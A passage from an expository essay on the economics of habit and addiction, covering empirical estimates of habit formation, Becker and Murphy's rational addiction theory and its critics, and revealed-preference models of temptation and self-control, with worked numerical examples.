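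Only 53 households needed a habit in the model to pass the characteristics test. Auer could not tell which characteristics the habit was for, because habits for sugar alone, sodium alone or all 23 characteristics gave almost identical results. The model also allows past consumption to have a positive or negative effect, so some of these households may have been tired of sweet cereal rather than used to it. Purchases are also an imperfect measure of consumption, because people can store cereal.

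### How large are measured habits?

Most economists who measure habits assume the additive form, usually with one period of memory, u(cₜ − γcₜ₋₁). They estimate γ, the fraction of last period's consumption that counts as the habit, often from consumption growth. If a household's spending grew by 2 per cent more than usual last year and γ is 0.6, it should grow by 1.2 per cent more than usual this year, other things being equal. Using growth removes fixed differences between households in how much they like to spend.

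Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of γ from 81 published studies. The mean is 0.4, but the average is 0.6 in studies of national or other aggregate data and 0.1 in studies of individual households. This gap is still 0.5 after controlling for 30 features of the studies, such as the frequency of the data.

*Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2015), an earlier working-paper version of the analysis, found no sign that journals favour particular results, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the gap. The time period does matter, with estimates from monthly data about 0.3 lower. This is because over a month even shoes are durable goods, and people rarely buy them two months in a row.

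Measurement error can also hide habits. Suppose a household spends 100 every year, but one year's spending is wrongly recorded as 110. Its spending appears to grow by 10 per cent and then fall by 9 per cent, so high growth seems to lead to low growth. Such errors can dominate a single household's records. They partly cancel out in national totals, but they still matter there. Sommer (2007), in *Habit Formation and Aggregate Consumption Dynamics*, found that allowing for measurement error and other temporary disturbances raised the estimated persistence of quarterly consumption growth from 0.3 to about 0.7. Household surveys also tend to cover short periods and only part of spending, often just food.

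But aggregate estimates may be too high. National consumption would grow smoothly even without habits if people were slow to notice changes in their incomes. Averaging the data over time can also make growth look smoother. In research that Demuynck and Verriest cite, Auld and Grootendorst applied a standard test for addiction to aggregate data and found milk to be more addictive than cigarettes.

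So neither figure is a reliable measure of habit, and better household data may not produce estimates near 0.1. The US credit-card study *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses* estimates the strength of a household's own habit at 0.503, which is much closer to the aggregate average.

Zhou (2020), in *Survey Evidence on Habit Formation*, instead asked people to choose between hypothetical spending histories, since each person has only one real past. An experiment with real money would have to change people's spending by thousands of dollars a month for about two years. Zhou surveyed 359 people in the United States and questioned 139 of them again 20 days later, with the questions and answers in a different order, to separate their preferences from careless replies.

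The answers in Zhou's study imply that about 67 per cent of a habit wears off each year, so about a third is left after one year and a ninth after two. This is much slower than in the main test by Demuynck and Verriest, who considered only rates of 70 per cent or more per quarter, at which less than 1 per cent of a habit survives a year. But they studied tobacco, whereas Zhou studied total spending. In Zhou's study, about 18 per cent of the habit comes from other people's past consumption and the rest from one's own.

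Zhou also found that the answers fit neither the additive nor the ratio form of utility, although they implied that a stronger habit makes extra consumption more valuable. If that is right, nearly all the estimates of γ come from a formula that does not describe people's preferences. But the answers were hypothetical, and someone who has never lived on half their income may be wrong about how long it would take to get used to it.

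### Paying people to start

The most direct test is to create a habit. An experimenter pays a randomly chosen group of people to do something for a few weeks, stops paying, and checks whether they still do it more than people who weren't paid. Because the choice is random, the two groups have similar tastes at the start, and any drift in tastes should affect both equally.

Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, offered some students $100 to go to the gym eight times in four weeks. After the payments ended, these students' attendance had risen relative to the control groups'. The whole increase came from people who had not been going regularly, which makes sense if regular visitors already had the habit.

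Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, ran a similar experiment and found a smaller effect of about a quarter of a visit per week, which largely faded after the winter vacation. The fading suggests that the students had formed a habit, which weakens when people stop going. If they had simply discovered that they liked the gym, they should still have known it in January.

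A much larger trial suggests that lasting effects are uncommon. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, tested 54 four-week programmes on about 61,000 members of a US gym chain. About 45 per cent of the programmes significantly raised attendance while they ran, but only 8 per cent measurably affected it afterwards. Many of the programmes offered only small rewards, so they may not have changed behaviour enough to build a habit.

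A handwashing experiment provides stronger evidence. In *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues gave households in rural India soap dispensers with sensors that recorded when people used them. Some households received feedback on their handwashing or rewards for it, and they kept washing more after these ended. The researchers also told some households in advance that handwashing would bring greater benefits later. Those households began washing more before the change, as people would if they knew that washing now would make washing later easier.

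These experiments involve habits that most people would like to have. No ethics board would let researchers pay non-smokers to take up smoking, so economists who study cigarettes have mostly had to rely on how smoking responds to past and expected future prices.

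## Could a harmful habit be a rational plan?

The theory behind those price studies comes from Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They argue that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational, meaning that the addict has stable preferences, looks ahead and follows a consistent plan. The addict in their model knows that a cigarette today will do damage later and increase the desire for more, but smokes it because the benefit outweighs those effects.

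### Less pleasure, more desire

The person has a habit stock, which Becker and Murphy call consumption capital. A good is harmful if a larger stock lowers the person's utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them, so the theory also covers people addicted to jogging or religion. Heavier past use of a harmful good makes the same dose less satisfying, which is known as tolerance.

For example, suppose a person either smokes for a whole year (c = 1) or doesn't smoke at all (c = 0). The stock h follows the averaging rule with α at one half, and δ = 0.9. The year's utility, after paying for the cigarettes, is

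c(1 + 7h) − 9h

| Habit stock | Utility if smoking | Utility if not smoking | Gain from smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −9 | 8 |

A larger stock lowers utility whether or not the person smokes, but it raises the gain from smoking. A myopic person looks only at the last column and always smokes. If they start with no habit, their utility is 1 in the first year, 0 in the second and −0.5 in the third, then falls towards −1.

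A foresighted person also considers what the cigarettes will do to later years. In Becker and Murphy's first-order condition, the person consumes up to the point where the marginal utility of one more unit equals its full price:

∂u/∂c = μp + future cost

Here p is the market price, μ converts money into utility, and the future cost is the discounted harm from the stock that the unit adds. For a beneficial good, the future cost is negative.

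The utility figures in the example already include the price, so the person compares the gain from smoking with the future loss of utility. With these values of α and δ, a year of smoking adds a discounted total of 0.82 to the stocks of later years, as with the additive habit earlier. If the person will not smoke again, each unit of stock lowers their utility by 9 a year, so the future loss is 7.4. Someone with no habit would gain only 1 from smoking, so they don't start.

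For someone who will go on smoking, a unit of stock lowers utility by only 2 a year, because it also adds 7 to the gain from smoking. A lifelong smoker with a stock of 1 continues because the gain from smoking, 8, exceeds the future loss, which is now 1.6. Their discounted utility is −10 if they continue and −16.4 if they quit. They can no longer get the 0 they would have had if they had never built up a habit.

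### When desire outruns the cost

A stock that raises the desire for a good does not always make it addictive. The future cost may rise with the stock too, as it would if each further year of drinking did more damage to the liver than the last. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted only if consuming more now leads them to consume more later, which requires adjacent complementarity. With quadratic utility, the condition is

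(ρ + 2d) × g > m

where ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, d is the rate at which the stock wears off, g is how much a unit of stock adds to the marginal utility of consumption, and m is how fast the harm from an extra unit of stock grows as the stock rises.

If d = 0.2, g = 1 and m = 0.6, the good is not addictive for a person with a discount rate of 0.1, since the left side is 0.5. It is addictive for a person with a rate of 0.3, since the left side is then 0.7. The same drug can therefore addict an impatient person and not a patient one. (In the smoking example m is zero, so the condition holds for everyone.)

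### Thresholds, abrupt quitting and binges

When adjacent complementarity is strong, a steady level of consumption can be unstable. Suppose that a fifth of the stock wears off each year, and that a person with a stock of 50 packs smokes 10 packs a year, which exactly replaces what wears off. Their best plan is to smoke a quarter of a pack more for each extra pack in the stock. With a stock of 60, they would smoke 12.5 packs while 12 wore off, so both the stock and their smoking would grow. With a stock of 40, they would smoke 7.5 packs while 8 wore off, so both would shrink.

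The stock of 50 is a threshold. Becker and Murphy expect people below such a threshold to drift towards abstention and people above it to drift towards heavy use, perhaps up to a stable level. They therefore expect few people to use a highly addictive good in small amounts. They think cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern and that alcohol, which is not addictive for many people, fits it less well.

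An unstable steady state produces a gradual change, so it does not by itself explain why people quit "cold turkey". Complementarity must also be strong enough to make intermediate levels of consumption unattractive, as it is in the smoking example. At a stock of 0.5, the gain from smoking is 4.5, which is more than the future loss for someone who will go on smoking (1.6) but less than the future loss for someone who will quit (7.4). Smoking now therefore makes sense only for someone who will continue, and the two plans have the same total value. The best plan is to smoke forever if the stock is slightly larger and to stop at once if it is slightly smaller.

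A small change can then have a large effect. If a permanent tax reduces the utility of each year of smoking by 0.6, a lifelong smoker keeps smoking, because continuing is worth −16 and quitting is worth −16.4. If the tax reduces utility by 0.7, continuing is worth −17, so they quit immediately. Becker and Murphy conclude that quitting abruptly is not a sign of weak will, since the person accepts a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain.

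Temporary events can also push a rational person over the threshold. Suppose a soldier with no habit faces two years of combat stress, during which smoking gives 5 extra units of utility a year. The best plan is to smoke in both years, which leaves a stock of 0.75, and then keep smoking for life. This plan is worth 3.1 in total, compared with 0 for abstaining, even though utility is negative in the years after the war. Becker and Murphy use soldiers in Vietnam as an example, and note that most of those who became addicted to drugs there quit after returning home, though many did not.

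Becker and Murphy define a binge as a cycle in consumption. To produce one, they must also assume that the person has two stocks. In the case of overeating, one stock is a habit of eating, which raises the desire for food and wears off quickly. The other is body weight, which lowers the desire for food and changes slowly. Eating builds up the habit first, so the person eats more and more until they have gained enough weight to make them cut back. The habit then fades, so they keep eating little until their weight is low enough for the cycle to start again.

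### Do smokers respond to future prices?

Suppose a smoker with a stock of 0.6, who would otherwise smoke for life, learns that the government will introduce the tax next year, reducing the utility of smoking by 0.7. Their best plan is now to quit immediately, before the tax begins, because another year of smoking would strengthen the habit and make quitting more painful. A myopic smoker would not react to the announcement. Becker and Murphy therefore regard the effect of expected future prices as a major way to distinguish rational smokers from myopic ones.

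Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested whether people smoke more when past and future prices are lower. The standard equation for such tests, as Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, describe it, is

cₜ = b₀ + b₁cₜ₋₁ + b₂cₜ₊₁ + b₃pₜ

A positive b₁ is evidence of habit, and a positive b₂ is evidence of foresight. Unmeasured factors that affect smoking this year may also affect it in the years before and after, so Becker and colleagues proposed using past and future prices to isolate the part of past and future smoking that prices explain.

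Their results tended to support the theory. Current smoking was lower when past or future prices were higher, and the long-run price elasticity was almost twice the short-run one. For instance, if a lasting 10 per cent price rise cut smoking by 4 per cent at first, it would eventually cut it by almost 8 per cent as habits weakened. A cigarette tax would therefore raise considerably less money in the long run than in the short run.

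Sales figures can mislead here because people may stockpile cigarettes before a price rise. In *Harmful Addiction* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer cite work by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi that separated sales from consumption. People bought more cigarettes before an expected price rise but smoked fewer, as the theory predicts.

Becker and Murphy also point to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. One study they cite estimated that cigarette consumption per person was 34 per cent lower 11 years later. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third in the same period, even though people generally think of the young as impatient. This shows that many people care about their future health, but not that they foresee how smoking will change their tastes, which the theory requires.

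The price evidence also cannot sharply separate Becker and Murphy's consistent planners from people with present bias, who don't stick to their plans. Dragone and Raggi point out that both groups' responses to prices would take the same form.

### Addicted to milk

Auld and Grootendorst used this standard test to get their milk result. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, they report that eggs and oranges also appear rationally addictive. Their simulations produced false evidence of rational addiction when consumption changed slowly from year to year, or when even a small part of the variation in prices depended on demand.

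Slow changes in taste could look like foresight. Suppose national milk consumption has a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next, purely because tastes drift. If a researcher predicts each year's consumption from the years before and after, both years get a coefficient of 0.49, because each year in a slowly changing series resembles the years on either side. Using prices to isolate part of the variation should remove this problem, but only if prices are unrelated to the drift in tastes.

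Dragone and Raggi blame the equation. The best plan must satisfy it, but so do infinitely many other paths, all of which eventually explode. They instead estimate the equation for the best plan, in which consumption depends on last year's consumption and on past, current and future prices. This equation does not include future consumption, so they test for foresight by checking whether next year's price affects this year's consumption.

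They first tried this on simulated consumers, some with foresight and some with only persistent consumption, and it told the two apart even in aggregate data. This was a fairly easy test, because both kinds of simulated behaviour fit the equation they were estimating. They then returned to the Canadian data:

| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price (standard error) |
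|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.14 (0.02) |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.29 (0.17) |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.02 (0.05) |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.14 (0.12) |

Only cigarettes pass, with a short-run elasticity of −0.23 and a long-run one of −0.59. But the estimate for milk is larger in size than that for cigarettes and fails only because it is imprecise. Dragone and Raggi count an effect of either sign as foresight, reasoning that people might stockpile before a price rise, so a slightly more precise estimate would have led them to classify milk as addictive again. The negative sign for cigarettes is better evidence, because stockpiling would produce a positive one.

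### Why no restriction could help

If smokers follow such a plan, restricting their choices can only hurt them, unless their smoking harms other people. For example, once the soldier is home with a stock of 0.75, smoking for life is worth −9.1 to him and quitting is worth −12.3, so a ban would leave him 3.2 worse off. If the ban had applied from the start of the war, he would have lost the whole plan, which was worth 3.1. Becker and Murphy accept that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, but argue that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming.

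Gul and Pesendorfer compare harmful consumption in this theory to disinvestment, since the person gains now in exchange for lower utility later. Forcing a rational addict to abstain cannot make the addict better off, just as forcing a profit-maximising firm to invest more cannot raise its profits. Under this theory, as Røgeberg (2020) summarises it in *Addiction Classics*, addiction needs no more government attention than any other consumption choice.

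That leaves only the costs smokers impose on others. The Cato Institute's *smoking internalities* describes these as fairly small by most measures, because smokers add to public medical costs but often die before collecting the pensions they paid for.

This conclusion depends on the smoker planning ahead from the first cigarette. Suppose a boy smokes myopically until his stock is close to 1 and only then starts to plan. Banning cigarettes at that point would hurt him, since quitting is worth −16.4 and smoking −10. If a ban had kept him from smoking as a boy, he would have reached the same age with a stock of zero and a future worth 0. Evidence that adult smokers respond to future prices does not rule this case out.

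### Learning too late

Many addicts say they wish they had never started. Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, show that people can have this regret even if they planned rationally. They assume that an addictive good harms some people more than others, and that consumers have beliefs about how much it would harm them but can learn more only by consuming it. Consumers update their beliefs correctly, but some find out that they are prone to addiction only after they have become addicted.

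Suppose that people who are prone to addiction have the utility in the smoking example, while everyone else gets 1 from each year of smoking and never forms a habit. People learn which type they are after smoking for a year. For those who aren't prone, a lifetime of smoking is worth 10. Those who are prone end the year with a stock of 0.5, and their total is −6.4 whether they then continue or quit. Trying smoking is therefore rational for anyone who thinks their chance of being prone is below 61 per cent. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent expects to gain 8.4, and if they turn out to be prone, they will regret a decision that was sensible when they made it.

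Orphanides and Zervos find that people who are prone to addiction but believe that "it could not happen to them" are the most likely to be drawn in. Such beliefs weaken the case against restrictions. If one person in a group of ten is prone, a ban spares that person a loss of 6.4 but deprives the other nine of benefits totalling 90. If seven are prone but everyone puts the chance at one in ten, the ban prevents losses of about 45 and takes away benefits of only 30, even though everyone is choosing rationally given what they believe. Telling people the true risk would be better than a ban if it stopped only the prone from starting, but in this example it would have the same effect because nobody would then try smoking.

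Bose and Makris (2010), in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption and the Value of Information*, work out which information matters. The consumer in their two-period model knows what smoking does to health but is unsure whether it causes later cravings. When a craving comes, the consumer gives in if

B > δ × D × π × Δ

where B is the immediate benefit of giving in, D is the loss from having another craving next period, π is the consumer's belief that smoking causes cravings, and Δ is how much it would raise the chance of one if so. With B = 1, D = 4, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the consumer gives in if π is below 56 per cent. Convincing them that smoking is addictive would change their choice, while another warning about its health effects would tell them nothing new.

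### Prediction and welfare

Røgeberg rejects the whole approach. In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, he argues that economists treat rational addiction as a possibly true explanation, and use it to judge welfare, although its assumptions are wildly inaccurate and no evidence could refute it. In a message that Gelman (2009) posted on his blog, Røgeberg objects that, under the theory, people inject heroin at increasing rates because they have planned their future consumption and found this the best way to manage their "addiction stocks".

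He is partly right about the evidence. The theory does make predictions that could fail, such as those about the effect of future prices. But Becker and Murphy set no upper limit on how heavily a person may discount the future. They acknowledge that even a completely myopic person formally meets their definition of rationality, though they question whether such a person deserves to be called rational. They also interpret failed attempts to quit as experiments with different methods, and compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. With this much freedom, an economist can fit the theory to almost any individual addict.

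Assuming that people behave as if they had done the calculations may be good enough for predicting how a tax will affect sales, but it does not justify the welfare conclusion. Suppose news of a coming tax rise simply reminds smokers that they have been meaning to quit, and some of them do. Future prices would then affect present smoking as Becker and Murphy predict, but there would be no reason to think that those who kept smoking had chosen what was best for them.

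### When does the harm occur?

Even if every addict planned perfectly, their choices would not show whether the addiction was harmful in Becker and Murphy's sense. That definition depends on when a person experiences utility, which choices do not reveal, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2004) show in an earlier draft of *Harmful Addiction*.

Suppose a drug gives enjoyment u(d) in the year a person takes it and a loss of αu(d) a year later. (In this argument, α measures the later harm.) Utility in any year is then u(dₜ) − αu(dₜ₋₁), and the discounted total from year 1 is

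(1 − αδ)[u(d₁) + δu(d₂) + δ²u(d₃) + …] − αu(d₀)

The last term depends only on past consumption, which the person can no longer change. The rest is the discounted utility of someone who gets (1 − αδ)u(d) from the drug immediately and suffers no harm later. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, 1 − αδ is 0.55. If u(d) is 10, the person who suffers the harm gains 10 now and loses 5 next year, which is equivalent to losing 4.5 today. The net gain is 5.5, the same as the unharmed person gets immediately. Both would take the drug if it meant giving up 5 units of utility today, and both would refuse it if it meant giving up 6.

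The same method works when there is a habit. In the smoking example, suppose that each unit of stock a person carries into next year lowers utility this year by 18 and raises it next year by 20. With δ = 0.9, these amounts cancel out, apart from a fixed gain of 20 for each unit of stock the person starts with. The year's utility becomes

c(7h − 8) + 2h

| | Original utility | After the change in timing |
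|---|---|---|
| First year of smoking with no habit | 1 | −8 |
| Each year of lifelong smoking | −1 | 1 |
| First year after a lifelong smoker quits | −9 | 2 |

Every choice stays the same under the new formula. People with no habit still refuse to start, and people with a stock above 0.5 still smoke for life. But a larger stock now raises utility whether or not the person smokes, so the harmful addiction has become beneficial, like jogging, which is unpleasant at first and pays off later. A foresighted smoker's choices therefore can't show whether a lifelong smoker's future is worth 10 less than that of someone with no habit, as under the original formula, or 10 more, as under the new one.

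Medical records help with some of this, because they show that lung cancer develops long after the smoking that causes it. Gul and Pesendorfer doubt that data other than choices could settle the matter, because it is unclear which data would be relevant or how a planner would obtain them. Their doubt seems too strong for cancer but reasonable for craving and relief, which are hard to measure and may account for much of smoking's value to the smoker. Either way, an economist who relies on medical evidence is no longer judging welfare by choices alone.

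The 2004 draft extends the argument to people with present bias, but its two formulas don't match. With β = 0.6, next year's drug use has 0.41 times the weight of this year's in the formula with later harm and 0.54 times in the formula without it. Someone choosing between one unit of enjoyment this year and two next year would therefore take the one unit under the formula with later harm and the two units under the formula without it. The formulas imply the same choices only when β = 1, which is Becker and Murphy's case.

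Gul and Pesendorfer also object that the theory gives no reason why people should struggle with addiction more than with any other decision. Becker and Murphy's addict might pay a clinic to make quitting less painful, but would never pay just to have cigarettes out of reach, because the addict smokes only when smoking is the best option. A person who throws away a full packet to avoid smoking it tomorrow does not fit this description, and an observer can see that choice.

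## How can choices reveal a fear of one's own future tastes?

The smoker who throws away a full packet is in conflict with their own future tastes. The economist Peter Hammond analysed this kind of conflict in 1976 with an example that Lotito retells in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A potential addict is deciding whether to try a drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Never taking it comes second, and becoming an addict comes last. But once they have started, they will prefer carrying on to stopping.

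A naive chooser doesn't foresee that their tastes will change. They start, intending to stop, then change their mind and end up with the outcome they had ranked last. A sophisticated chooser predicts that they would not stop, so they compare only addiction and abstinence, and never start. A committed chooser gets the outcome they wanted most by removing the option of carrying on, for instance by relying on a friend who will supply only one dose. Lotito also describes the philosopher Edward McClennen's idea of a resolute chooser, who sticks to the original plan without such help, even when they no longer prefer it.

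### Choosing what to choose from

Watching who takes the drug would not tell these people apart from others with quite different tastes. Someone who refuses it may be sophisticated or may simply dislike it. Someone who becomes addicted may be naive, or may be one of Becker and Murphy's planners, who wanted that life from the start. An observer can learn more by also asking, before anyone has started, whether they would rather have access to one dose or to an open supply:

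| Person | Open supply or no drug? | One dose or open supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Open supply | No preference |
| Sophisticated | No drug | One dose |
| Planned addict | Open supply | Open supply |
| Dislikes the drug, would easily stop | No drug | No preference |

One dose and an open supply are both menus, or sets of options from which the person will choose later. Only the sophisticated person prefers the smaller menu, which is the single dose.

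The same test works for lunch. In the morning, a person chooses between a restaurant that serves only salad and one that serves salad and burgers. If they would rather eat salad and expect no trouble sticking to it, the burger makes no difference to them. If they strictly prefer {salad} to {salad, burger}, they expect either to eat the burger or to find it unpleasant to resist. Comparing {salad, burger} with a third menu, {burger}, can show which they expect. Someone who expects to give in has no preference between the two, since they would eat the burger either way, while someone who expects to resist prefers {salad, burger}.

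### The 2001 theorem

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, turned this idea into a theorem about how a person ranks menus before temptation strikes. It has four axioms:

- **Order.** The ranking of menus is complete and transitive.
- **Continuity.** Slightly changing the items on a menu never makes its value jump.
- **Independence.** If menu A is better than menu B, then a gamble between A and some third menu C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
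- **Set betweenness.** If A is at least as good as B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B.

Menus can be mixed, as the independence axiom requires, because their items can be lotteries. The axiom also requires the person not to care whether the gamble is resolved before or after they choose from the menu.

Set betweenness is the axiom that allows for temptation. A person who feels no temptation judges a menu by its best item, so adding a worse menu B to a menu A would make no difference. Under set betweenness, the addition can make the person worse off, but only through the most tempting item on the combined menu.

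Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the four axioms hold if and only if there are two utility functions, u and v, such that the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both x and y range over the items in A. On a menu with one item, the v terms cancel, so u is the commitment utility. The function v is the temptation utility. One can also write the formula as the largest value of u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)], which is commitment utility minus a self-control cost. The cost is the difference in temptation utility between the most tempting item and the one the person chooses.

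Suppose salad has a commitment utility of 10 and a temptation utility of 0. A burger has a commitment utility of 4, and its temptation utility is 4 for one person and 9 for another.

| Menu | Burger's temptation utility is 4 | Burger's temptation utility is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 10 | 10 |
| {salad, burger} | 6 | 4 |
| {burger} | 4 | 4 |

When both dishes are on the menu, the first person compares 10 + 0 for the salad with 4 + 4 for the burger. They eat the salad, but resisting the burger lowers their utility by 4, so the menu is worth 6. The second person compares 10 with 13 and eats the burger. Resisting would have lowered their utility by 9, which is more than the 6 units of commitment utility they lose by giving in.

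The first person eats salad at both restaurants, yet would give up as much as 4 units of utility to keep the burger off the menu. Someone who watched only their lunches might wrongly conclude that the burger was irrelevant to them.

The ranking of menus also reveals how tempting each item is. Suppose replacing the burger with pizza raises the value of the first person's menu from 6 to 7, and they still eat the salad. The pizza must then be 1 unit less tempting than the burger. The proof measures v this way, using lotteries that replace the tempting item with only a small probability so that the person's choice stays the same.

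Strictly, the theorem covers only the morning choice of a menu. The claim that the person maximises u + v at lunch is an interpretation, which Gul and Pesendorfer support with further axioms about pairs of a menu and a choice from it. For example, these axioms require that eating salad when only salad is available is at least as good as eating salad when a burger is also available.

### Strotz's changing tastes

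Robert Strotz proposed a different account in 1955. In his model, a person has a separate utility function for each period and chooses "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". In the morning, the person predicts what they will eat at lunch and judges the menu by the morning's tastes. The menu {salad, burger} is therefore worth 10 if they will eat the salad and 4 if they will eat the burger, and it can never be worth 6. As Gul and Pesendorfer observe in their work on addiction, commitment has value in such models only if it changes behaviour.

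The person in the right-hand column of the table ranks the menus as Strotz's model would. That model is the limiting case of the 2001 formula in which temptation becomes too hard to resist. It violates continuity, because a small change in the food can cause a jump in the menu's value. If a burger is slightly less tempting than salad, the person eats the salad and the menu is worth 10. If a small change in the recipe makes the burger slightly more tempting than the salad, the menu is worth only 4. Gul and Pesendorfer show that if continuity is suitably weakened and the other three axioms are kept, a person must fit either the 2001 formula or Strotz's model.

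Present bias is a common version of Strotz's model. A person with β = 0.6 and no other discounting values $30 a month away at $18, so they take $20 now, but they prefer the $30 if both payments are a month further off. Wathieu's habit model produces the same reversal, so the reversal alone does not show a fear of future tastes. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, suggest adding a third option, leaving the decision until the smaller payment is due. Someone who strictly prefers to commit now to the $30 reveals that the $20 is a temptation. Wathieu's consumer, who carries out every plan, would have no reason to prefer commitment.

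### Checking whether people predict themselves correctly

Strotz's model assumes that people know their future tastes. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, show how to infer from people's choices what tastes they expect to have, and then test whether they are right. They replace set betweenness with an axiom called no compromise, which requires a combined menu to be exactly as good as one of its two parts. This rules out the value of 6 in the lunch example. For problems with any finite number of periods and options, order and no compromise hold if and only if a general version of Strotz's model represents the person's ranking. The proof does not need lotteries.

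If a person prefers {salad} to {salad, burger} and is indifferent between {salad, burger} and {burger}, they must expect to eat the burger. To find out whether they are right, one also has to observe what they choose at lunch. The test is another axiom, independence of redundant alternatives, which requires that a person who chooses an item from a menu was earlier indifferent between that menu and the item alone. If choices in each later period are consistent, this axiom holds exactly when Strotz's model describes both the early ranking and the later choices.

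A naive person fails the test because they value {salad, burger} as highly as {salad} in the morning and then eat the burger. Someone who resists the burger with effort also fails, because they eat the salad, although they would have preferred a menu without the burger.

The paper also extends an earlier example in which a person in Strotz's model has no best plan. A person with β = 0.5 decides how much of a good to leave for two periods later. Their next self will save if they leave more than half a unit, but will spend if they leave exactly half. They want to leave as little as possible while still making the next self save, but there is no smallest amount above half a unit. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore approximate Strotz's model with self-control preferences, under which a best plan always exists. The approximation can be so close that no finite set of choices would distinguish the two.

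### Several temptations, or uncertain ones

In the 2001 formula, only the most tempting item on the menu matters. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this excludes ordinary dieters. Their dieter wants to eat broccoli but may crave something sweet or salty. Adding chocolate cake or potato chips to a menu of broccoli makes it worse. Adding both makes it worse than adding either one alone, which violates set betweenness.

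In their numerical version, broccoli is worth 3 as a commitment and each snack is worth 0. The dieter is equally likely to crave something sweet or something salty. If cake is the only snack available, the dieter gives in to a sweet craving but resists the cake without effort during a salty one, so the menu is worth 1.5. If both snacks are available, the dieter always gives in, and the menu is worth 0. Two temptations might also be harder to resist than one even if the dieter knew what they would crave. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged both possibilities in 2001 but excluded them to keep their model close to the standard one.

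Dekel and colleagues' other example adds a compromise, low-fat frozen yogurt. The dieter's commitment utilities are 6 for broccoli, 4 for yogurt and 0 for ice cream. Half the time the dieter has no craving and eats the broccoli. The rest of the time the temptation utilities are 0 for broccoli, 6 for yogurt and 8 for ice cream.

| Menu | Value |
|---|---|
| {broccoli, ice cream} | 3 |
| {yogurt} | 4 |
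| {broccoli, ice cream, yogurt} | 4 |
| {broccoli, yogurt} | 5 |

(The article prints 5 for the menu with all three, but its utilities give 4.) Adding yogurt to broccoli and ice cream improves the menu because the dieter can eat yogurt when the craving comes. The 2001 formula cannot produce this pattern. The menu of broccoli and yogurt is better than yogurt alone, so a dieter who knew what they would crave must expect to choose broccoli over yogurt. Adding yogurt could then only make resisting harder.

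To allow for such people, Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two weaker axioms. The first, desire for commitment, requires every menu to contain at least one item that the person would be at least as happy to have alone. The second, that approximate improvements are chosen, treats an item that improves a menu as one the person sometimes picks. If that item is worse than the best one available, the person must strictly prefer to have the best one alone. Given the basic conditions for a finite sum of utilities, these axioms hold if and only if the value of a menu is an average over possible cravings, each with its own self-control cost.

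The generalisation matters outside restaurants because few commitments remove exactly one temptation. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who commits to saving money to avoid overspending. If they are also tempted to put off home repairs, having less money to spend may make that problem worse. Uncertainty about temptation can also explain why people sometimes choose more commitment than they turn out to need, or too little.

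Their axioms still exclude people who are unsure what will be good for them. Someone who may feel ill by lunchtime could prefer a menu with both soup and salad to a menu with only one of them. If the menu also includes a burger, they might value flexibility more than they fear temptation, and an observer would then see no demand for commitment.

### When resisting gets harder and harder

Independence has critics too. Takeoka (2007), in *A Note on Certainty Effect and Self-Control*, describes someone who cannot resist a burger that is certain to arrive but can resist a 50 per cent chance of one. The 2001 formula rules this out. If each dish arrives with probability one half and the person otherwise gets nothing, the benefit of choosing the salad and the disutility of resisting the burger both halve, so the choice cannot change.

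In Takeoka's formula, the cost is a convex function of the gap in temptation utility, so each further unit of temptation adds at least as much to the cost as the last. If the cost is the square of the gap divided by 9, the person for whom the burger's temptation utility is 9 gives in to a guaranteed burger, because resisting it costs 9 and gains only 6. Resisting a 50% chance of a burger costs 2.25 and gains 3, so they choose the chance of salad.

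Convex costs also mean that an item nobody eats can change what a person does eat. Add a sandwich with a commitment utility of 8 and a temptation utility of 4:

| Dish | Value without the burger on the menu | Value with the burger on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Sandwich | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Burger | Not available | 4.0 |

The person eats the salad when there is no burger on the menu, but adding the burger makes holding out for salad too hard, so they eat the sandwich. Under the 2001 formula, they would rank the dishes by u + v whatever else was on the menu, so adding the burger could not make them switch from the salad to the sandwich.

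The example also fits a formula from Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), which Takeoka expresses in the same terms. They start with a game between a patient long-run self and a series of impulsive short-run selves, and show that its outcome solves a single maximisation problem. In the case Takeoka describes, the cost of self-control is a constant times the gap in temptation utility, raised to a power above 1. Fudenberg and Levine, too, doubt that independence holds when the options are lotteries. Their version can accommodate experiments in which people resist temptation less when their minds are busy, as if self-control were a limited resource.

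These objections do not undermine the basic test, because a person who strictly prefers {salad} to {salad, burger} reveals a temptation under any of the formulas. The objections do change how an economist would predict behaviour on one menu from choices on another.

### Tempted by the menu

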